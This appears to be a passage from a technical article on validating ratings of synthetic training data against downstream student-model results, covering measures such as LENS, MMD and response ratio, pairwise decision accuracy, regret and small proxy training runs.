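2. A second model uses this description to rate how likely each synthetic example is to come from the real dataset, on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely. It also rates how likely the example is to be synthetic.
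3. The second model rates real examples in the same way, to provide a baseline.
4. The method divides each rating by its baseline and calculates the "real" share of the total.

Suppose a synthetic example gets 3 for "real" and 2 for "synthetic", on a scale from 0 to 4, while real examples average 3.2 and 1.6. Dividing by those averages gives adjusted ratings of 0.94 and 1.25, so the example's score is 0.94/(0.94 + 1.25), or 0.43. A score near 0.5 means the model rated the example much as it rates real ones. To reduce the effect of order, LENS repeats this with the differences described in the opposite direction, then averages over all examples.

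The table shows rank correlations with the students' results. The figures for database queries and images are averages over three tests each.

| Measure | Sentiment | Database queries | Images | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS (32B model) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| MMD | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| MAUVE (overlap of the two distributions) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| How easily a classifier separates real from synthetic (less is better) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
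| Diversity of the synthetic data alone | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.11 |

LENS is evidence that a language model can help rank datasets when it has real examples to compare them with. Its correlations were positive on average for all four tasks, and higher with the written description than without it. But measures that use no language model to judge the text did better on three of the tasks. LENS led on web navigation, but with a very weak correlation of 0.15. Training on its three highest-ranked datasets gave an average success rate of 26.3%, compared with 25.8% for all datasets.

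The gains were larger on the simpler tasks. For sentiment, the average dataset gave an F1 score of 49.6. The three datasets that LENS ranked highest averaged 52.0, and the three that were hardest to tell from real tweets averaged 55.3.

These measures need enough real examples to be reliable. For database queries, doubling the number of real examples from 25 to 50 raised LENS's average correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 and MAUVE's from 0.23 to 0.67. The measures are quick to compute. LENS took about 15 seconds per dataset on one high-end GPU, and MMD took 19 seconds for 32 datasets once the vectors had been computed.

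In the railway experiment, GPT-4o rated real questions below their imitations. Comparing generated questions with real ones can't produce that result, because the real ones are the standard. But if the same real questions also serve as prompt examples, a generator can score well by copying them, so a team should keep some out of the prompts and use those for the comparison.

*DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, supports the same approach with similar limits. It compared measures across six domains and more than one student model. An MMD score against a sample from the target domain had the strongest average correlation with the students' results in four domains, with correlations above 0.70 in math, science and medicine. Quality and diversity scores predicted results only in some domains, or correlated positively in one case and negatively in another. No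 measure predicted results well in finance or law.

That test was probably easier than comparing several generators on one task, because the candidates were public datasets, some from outside the domain. A measure can get a high correlation in math just by separating datasets that contain math from those that don't, even if it can't show which of two good math datasets is better.

### Answer length relative to the prompt

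The simplest measure to do well is the *response ratio*, the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared it with total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, and how rare the response's words are.

They sorted the examples in two existing datasets by each measure and divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. They then trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each group, for 48 runs in total. Response ratio was the most consistent of the four measures. Its top group led to low perplexity on unseen examples with both models and both datasets.

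Similarity between prompt and response looked useful in one dataset, but in the other the group with middling similarity did best. That group contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples and regrouped the rest, the middle group no longer did best. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response ratio.

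Part of the advantage may come from the training budget, which counted prompt tokens even though a model learns mostly from predicting responses. A budget of one million tokens includes 100,000 response tokens if the examples are 10% response, and 700,000 if they are 70% response. The groups might have differed less if they had contained equal numbers of response tokens.

The results were also less clear when LLM judges graded the trained models' answers, because the three groups' scores largely overlapped. The team used one random seed and a tenth of each dataset. It compared groups of examples within a dataset, so it didn't test whether response ratio predicts which generator trains the better model.

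A generator could easily raise its ratio by padding its answers, and longer answers can harm the student model. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) trained students on explanations from 11 generators. The nine generators whose explanations averaged 725 characters or fewer all produced usable students, while the two that averaged more than 1,200 characters produced students that failed.

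In the same study, the share of a generator's examples that passed a quality filter had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with student performance. One generator with a 22% pass rate produced a usable student, while another with an 88% pass rate produced one of the two failures.

### What the better measures have in common

The most promising measures compare the data with something outside the individual example. CAR and GRACE use the student model, RoSE uses other generators' data, and MMD and LENS use real examples. Topic coverage, which ranked all three railway methods correctly, uses the source documents. Each measure therefore fails when what it compares the data with is missing or misleading.

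| Measure | What a team needs | Main cost | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | A good reward model and the student | Scoring every answer with both | Little gain over the reward model alone; may reward a style that graders like |
| GRACE | The student's parameters | Gradients on a small sample | Tested only on math |
| RoSE | Several generators and a few human examples | Many small training runs | Weak without human examples in the prompts; may favor the most typical generator |
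| MMD and similar measures | Unlabelled real examples | Converting examples to vectors | Poor on web navigation, finance and law |
| LENS | Unlabelled real examples | LLM calls for every example scored | Weak on images and web navigation |
| Response ratio | Nothing extra | Almost none | Easy to inflate; irrelevant if the student doesn't learn from responses |

The correlations in these studies are not directly comparable. The generators in the study by Xu and colleagues ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and such different models are easier to rank than three prompts for the same model. A high correlation can also come mainly from recognizing the worst candidates, which doesn't help a team choose between the best two. RoSE's average loss of 0.76 points is more informative for that choice, because it measures how much performance a team loses by using the score to pick a generator.

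## How should a rating be checked against downstream results?

None of the measures in the last section worked on every task, and in AgoraBench GPT-4o's ratings ranked generators fairly well in math but no better than guessing in code. A team that wants to choose methods by rating therefore has to test the rating on its own problem. The company with the repair manuals could do this in seven steps:

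1. Write down the decision the rating will inform, and the smallest gain that would change it. For example, the company might switch methods only for an extra 3 points of search accuracy.
2. Choose at least six data-generation methods that really differ, including some that are probably close in quality.
3. Remove near-duplicates and anything that overlaps with the test questions, then cut every dataset to the same number of examples or tokens.
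4. Train on each dataset several times with different random seeds, using every student model and task for which the company wants to rely on the rating.
5. Before anyone sees the training results, have the judge rate a random sample from each dataset without knowing which method wrote it.
6. Compare the order of the ratings with the order of the training results.
7. Repeat the comparison with new methods that played no part in designing the rubric.

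### Making the comparison fair

Whether to compare datasets of equal size or equal cost depends on the decision the comparison will inform. Comparing datasets of equal size shows whether one method's examples improve downstream performance more than another's. But a company with a fixed budget may care more about what each method produces for the same money.

The methods should differ in ways that might mislead the judge, such as polish and length. If all six produce equally polished questions, a judge that favors polish will raise all their ratings equally, and the bias can't show up in the test.

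The company can also add deliberately damaged data as a control. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) did this in *SynAE* to check measures of synthetic test data for AI agents. In one series, they masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in real instructions and had a language model fill the gaps, so they knew how much damage each dataset had. The company could replace half of a dataset with copies of the other half, or pair a third of the questions with the wrong passages. If the damage lowers search accuracy but not the rating, the rating misses that fault. The damaged datasets shouldn't count among the six methods, because faults this obvious would make the rating look better than it is.

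When datasets are compared using identical training settings, the choice of settings can change which dataset performs best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset performed better than the stricter version at one learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) but worse at a slightly higher one. It is fairer to tune the learning rate for each dataset, as a team would before training a model it meant to use.

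Repeated runs show how much of a difference could be due to chance. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* reports a fine-tuning check in which the median gap between two runs on the same data was 0.46 points, while the fully refined and unrefined datasets differed by 0.51. The generating model also produces different data each time, so Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) repeated the generation step three times when they compared ten generators in six languages in *Polyglot Teachers*.

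Miranda and colleagues also show why ratings should be checked on more than one student model. They ranked 12 generators for student models from four families, and the correlation between any two students' rankings was between 0.57 and 0.87. They call the best generators consistent, and Gemma 3 27B was in the top three for all four students, but each student had a different generator in first place. The ranking score also includes properties of the data, such as diversity, that are the same for every student, so rankings based only on student performance might agree less.

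### Scoring the agreement

The next table shows invented results for six methods.

| Method | Search accuracy (%) | Average rating | Rank by accuracy | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.70 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 38 | 3.72 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 36 | 3.61 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 33 | 3.68 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 31 | 3.66 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 28 | 3.60 | 6 | 6 |

*Pairwise decision accuracy* is the share of method pairs that the rating puts in the right order. Six methods form 15 pairs, and the rating gets three of them wrong (A and B, C and D, C and E). Its decision accuracy is therefore 12/15, or 80%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing.

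A *rank correlation* expresses the same kind of agreement on a scale from −1, for a fully reversed order, to 1, for a perfect match. Kendall's tau subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{12 - 3}{15} = 0.6$$

Without ties, tau is always twice the decision accuracy minus one. Spearman's rho, the more common rank correlation, uses the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks. With $K$ methods,

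$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} = 0.77$$

Tau and rho here describe the same six methods, so a tau of 0.6 in one study does not necessarily mean weaker agreement than a rho of 0.77 in another.

*Regret* is the performance a team loses by following the rating. The company would choose B, which has the highest rating, and get 38% instead of 40% with A, so its regret would be 2 points. If it chose a method at random, its average regret would be 5.7 points.

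Regret can differ greatly between ratings with the same rank correlation. Suppose another rating puts D first and orders the other five correctly. It also gets 12 of 15 pairs right, for a tau of 0.6, but the company would lose 7 points by following it, which is worse than choosing at random would be on average. With 25 methods, a rating could put the worst one first and still get 276 of 300 pairs right, or 92%, if it ordered the rest correctly.

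Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest regret possible for a given Pearson correlation between scores and real outcomes across all candidates and tasks. With 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 still allows any regret, however large. Viola also looked at 25 text collections on which researchers had trained models of several sizes. The scores of the 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the 1-billion-parameter models, and even a correlation that high would still allow the worst choice of collection on every task. These are worst cases, and most real ratings with such high correlations would do far better, but they show why a team should report regret as well as correlation.

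Conversely, a rater can make a useful first choice but produce a poor ranking. In *DataSense-Bench* (2026), six AI agents selected groups of training examples and ranked them. On a test of calling software functions, every agent's top-ranked group beat random selection on average, by 0.35 to 1.78 points, but the agents' average rank correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.83.

A team that has the resources to train on two datasets can test the two highest-rated ones and keep the better one. In the example, the team would test B and A and keep A, which reduces the regret to zero. The rating that put D first would also have led the team to A, because it ranked A second. Wang and colleagues report this measure as *top-k regret*, where $k$ is the number of datasets the team tests.

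The company may later have to choose from only some of the six methods. Viola recommends also reporting the largest gap in downstream performance among the pairs that the rating puts in the wrong order. Here that gap is between C and E, so a company that could use only those two would lose 5 points by following the rating.

### How many methods are enough?

Six methods can be ranked in 720 different orders. If the rating had nothing to do with accuracy, every order would be equally likely, and 49 of them get at least 12 of the 15 pairs right. The chance of doing at least as well as the example is therefore 49/720, or about 0.068. This is an exact one-sided p-value, and it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

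The same count gives the requirement for other numbers of methods.

| Methods | Pairs | Chance that a random order is perfect | Correct pairs needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | Not possible |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 in 720 | 13 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 in 40,320 | 22 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 33 |

Three methods are too few to show whether a measure tracks downstream performance, whatever the result, so neither GPT-4o's ratings nor topic coverage could have passed this test in the railway experiment. With five methods, a perfect match between the measure and downstream results would be strong evidence.

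Rating more examples per method makes each average more precise but does not add methods to the comparison. With six methods, a rating that orders 80% of pairs correctly in the long run will get about 12 of the 15 pairs right, below the 13 required. With ten methods, it will get about 36 of 45 right, above the required 33.

The calculation assumes that the methods are independent. If three of the six differ only in one sentence of the prompt, the judge will probably make the same mistake about all three, and the comparison will provide less evidence than six independent methods would.

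It also assumes that the company tried only one rubric. If the company tests ten unrelated rubrics with no predictive value, the chance that at least one gets 12 or more pairs right is about 50%. Real rubrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but choosing the best of several still exaggerates how well that rubric works. The last step therefore uses new data-generation methods. The company should keep the rubric, judge and weights unchanged, and write down in advance what result would count as a success.

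### What difference can the training test detect?

The company can't blame the rating for getting a pair wrong if the training results don't show which method is better. Suppose two methods' students answer the same $n$ test questions, with $m$ training runs per method. The smallest true difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{s_q^2}{n} + \frac{2 s_r^2}{m}}$$

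Here $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the two students, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation across repeated runs of one method. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

If the two students disagree on a quarter of the questions, $s_q$ is about 50 points. With 2,000 questions, three runs and an $s_r$ of 1 point, the two terms are 1.25 and 0.67, and $d$ is about 3.9 points. An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 2.7 points.

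By this standard, the gaps between A and B, B and C, and D and E in the example are too small to show which method is better. The rating orders 10 of the other 12 pairs correctly. Its regret of 2 points also becomes uncertain, because A and B might be equally good.

Variation between runs can matter more than the number of questions. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that repeated runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data could have a standard deviation as high as 2 points of accuracy. With an $s_r$ of 2 and three runs, the smallest detectable difference rises to 5.5 points. Even unlimited test questions would reduce it only to 4.6 points, so the company would need more runs.

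If repeating every run is too expensive, a team can get a rough idea of the noise from the last few saved versions (*checkpoints*) of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that tests whose scores varied more among these checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different starting values or data orders, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 and 0.86. The evidence comes from 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for short fine-tuning runs.

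When two methods have nearly equal ratings, the company needs to know whether they are also equally useful. It can check this with an *equivalence test* like the one in the speech study. A nonsignificant difference is not enough to show that the methods are equivalent. The equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first method is worse by at least a chosen amount, and one to rule out that it is better by at least that amount. With a 5% threshold for each, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within those bounds.

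The company has already decided that only a 3-point gain would change its mind, so its bounds are −3 and +3. Suppose two methods differ by 0.5 points in two versions of the test:

| Standard error of the difference | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | −1.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 3.0 points | −4.4 to 5.4 | No | No |

The more precise test confirms the tie. The other leaves open that either method is better by 4 points.

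### From reading the data to full training

For the cheapest downstream test, the company gives an existing model the generated data to read while it answers test questions, as in the speech study. This requires no training, and Shin and Kim recommend doing it before paying for a training run, although it is a weak test of data meant to teach reasoning or style.

The next check is to train a small student model, which tests learning directly and takes little enough compute to repeat. For the search tool, this may be all the company needs, because the model it will use is small. A team building a large model has to assume that the datasets would rank in the same order for small and large students.

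That assumption can fail in fine-tuning. *MiCoTA* (2025) reports that training on a strong model's written-out reasoning improved a 14-billion-parameter student model. Students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters got worse, whether the reasoning came from the strong model or a mid-sized one. A team that tested only the small students would have rejected data that helped the larger one.

Full training, with the intended student and amount of data, is the most relevant test, but few teams can repeat it many times. A sensible compromise is to drop the weakest methods using tests that need less compute, then fully train only on data from the two or three that remain. To validate a rating, though, a team also needs results for the weak methods, because keeping only the best two leaves just one pair to compare.

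### Do small training runs predict large ones?

The best evidence comes from pretraining. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They ranked the collections by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and checked whether the ranking from small models matched the ranking from the 1-billion-parameter models.

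Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, using roughly 2% of the compute. The rating in the invented example had the same decision accuracy, but over 15 pairs instead of 300. For the same compute, eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better than ranking models of one size.

Tiny models were enough to rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly predictable until the runs were nearly as large as the target. The most useful benchmarks had a wide spread of scores between collections and little variation between runs. Heineman and colleagues expressed this as a ratio of signal (the spread) to noise (the variation). Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

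Small models may get almost every hard question wrong, so their accuracy scores barely differ. The probabilities they assign to the correct answers can still differ. When Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests but stayed near chance on two math tests.

Heineman and colleagues used a similar measure, the number of bits per byte of text that a model needs to encode the correct answer. With 150-million-parameter models, switching to this measure raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% when they ranked the text collections by average score over 30 tests, and from 51% to 90% on a hard math test. But they define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so the math result shows that small models predict how much probability a large model assigns to the right answer, not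 necessarily how often it gives that answer. Magnusson and colleagues likewise got above 80% in math only after changing the measure for the large models too.

Training settings may matter as much as model size. Wang and colleagues compared 23 versions of pretraining data and tuned the large models separately for each one. When the small models used standard learning rates, their rankings of the data had correlations below 0.75 with the tuned large model's rankings, but at much lower rates the correlations exceeded 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. The idea is that results from very small steps mainly reflect how well the data match the validation text, while larger steps add effects that depend on the settings. They recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on single-pass pretraining, so a team fine-tuning on synthetic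 questions would have to check it first.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used models with as few as 4 million parameters, trained on the *DataDecide* collections. They scored each model by how often the next token in solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B was among its five most likely predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This score ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly at about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. It was the best of 80 measures on those 25 collections, so some of its lead may be luck. The best measure for ranking data was not the best for their other tasks, and they did not test data selection for hard reasoning.

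With these results, there is more evidence for small runs as a proxy than for rubric ratings, but it comes from a somewhat different problem. The collections were mainly large web datasets, and the largest models had only about 1 billion parameters. Six sets of synthetic questions from the same generator may be harder to tell apart.

### Is validation worth the cost?

This procedure requires a lot of training, which teams use ratings to avoid. Training two student models on data from each of six methods, with three seeds, takes 36 runs, and confirming the result on four new methods takes another 24. At 24 GPU hours per run, the low end of the range in *MDCure*, the total is 1,440 GPU hours.

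Validating the rating makes no sense for a single decision, because once the company has trained on all six datasets, it knows which is best and no longer needs the ratings. Validation is worthwhile only if the company will make many similar choices. Comparing six new methods by training one student three times on each dataset takes 18 runs. If the rating replaced this training, it would save as many runs as validation used after four comparisons. If the company used the rating only to pick the top two methods for training, it would save 12 runs each time and need five comparisons, but this is safer because the company keeps checking the rating against real results.

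A validated rating can also go out of date. Viola examined how well automatic measures chose between translation systems in an annual competition. In 55 cases, the same measure scored the same language pair two years in a row, and its regret was higher in the second year in 39 of them. If only luck had changed, regret should have risen about half the time. The systems and types of text differed each year, much as a company's generators and documents would.

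Viola proves that, even for one new candidate of the same general kind as the old ones, a guarantee on regret that holds 95% of the time can be informative every time only with at least 19 tested candidates. With six, the guarantee must fail to rule out any loss, however large, at least 65% of the time. This is again a worst case. When Viola left out one translation system at a time, the regret measured on the others was at least as large as the regret with all systems in about 81% of cases.

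Changing the student model can be just as serious. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes a way to tailor reasoning data to a particular student, and tests the effect of training Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on each other's datasets. The mismatch could significantly lower performance, even though the two models belong to the same family. A rating that ranks datasets correctly for one model might therefore rank them incorrectly for the other.

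Sharing results can reduce the compute teams need to check ratings. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 GPU hours, but Magnusson and colleagues released the models, and Heineman, Patel and Viola all used them to test new ideas. Teams that rate data-generation methods could similarly publish every method's ratings and training results, the number of runs, and the decision the rating was meant to inform. The figures Kim and colleagues published for AgoraBench already make this kind of check possible.

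The company should also keep its own datasets and training results. If it changes the judge or the rubric, it can rate the stored samples again and compare the new ratings with the old results, which takes very little compute. After adjusting a rubric to fit those results, it would still need to confirm the rubric on a few new methods. If it changes the student or the task, the stored results no longer apply, and it has to train again.
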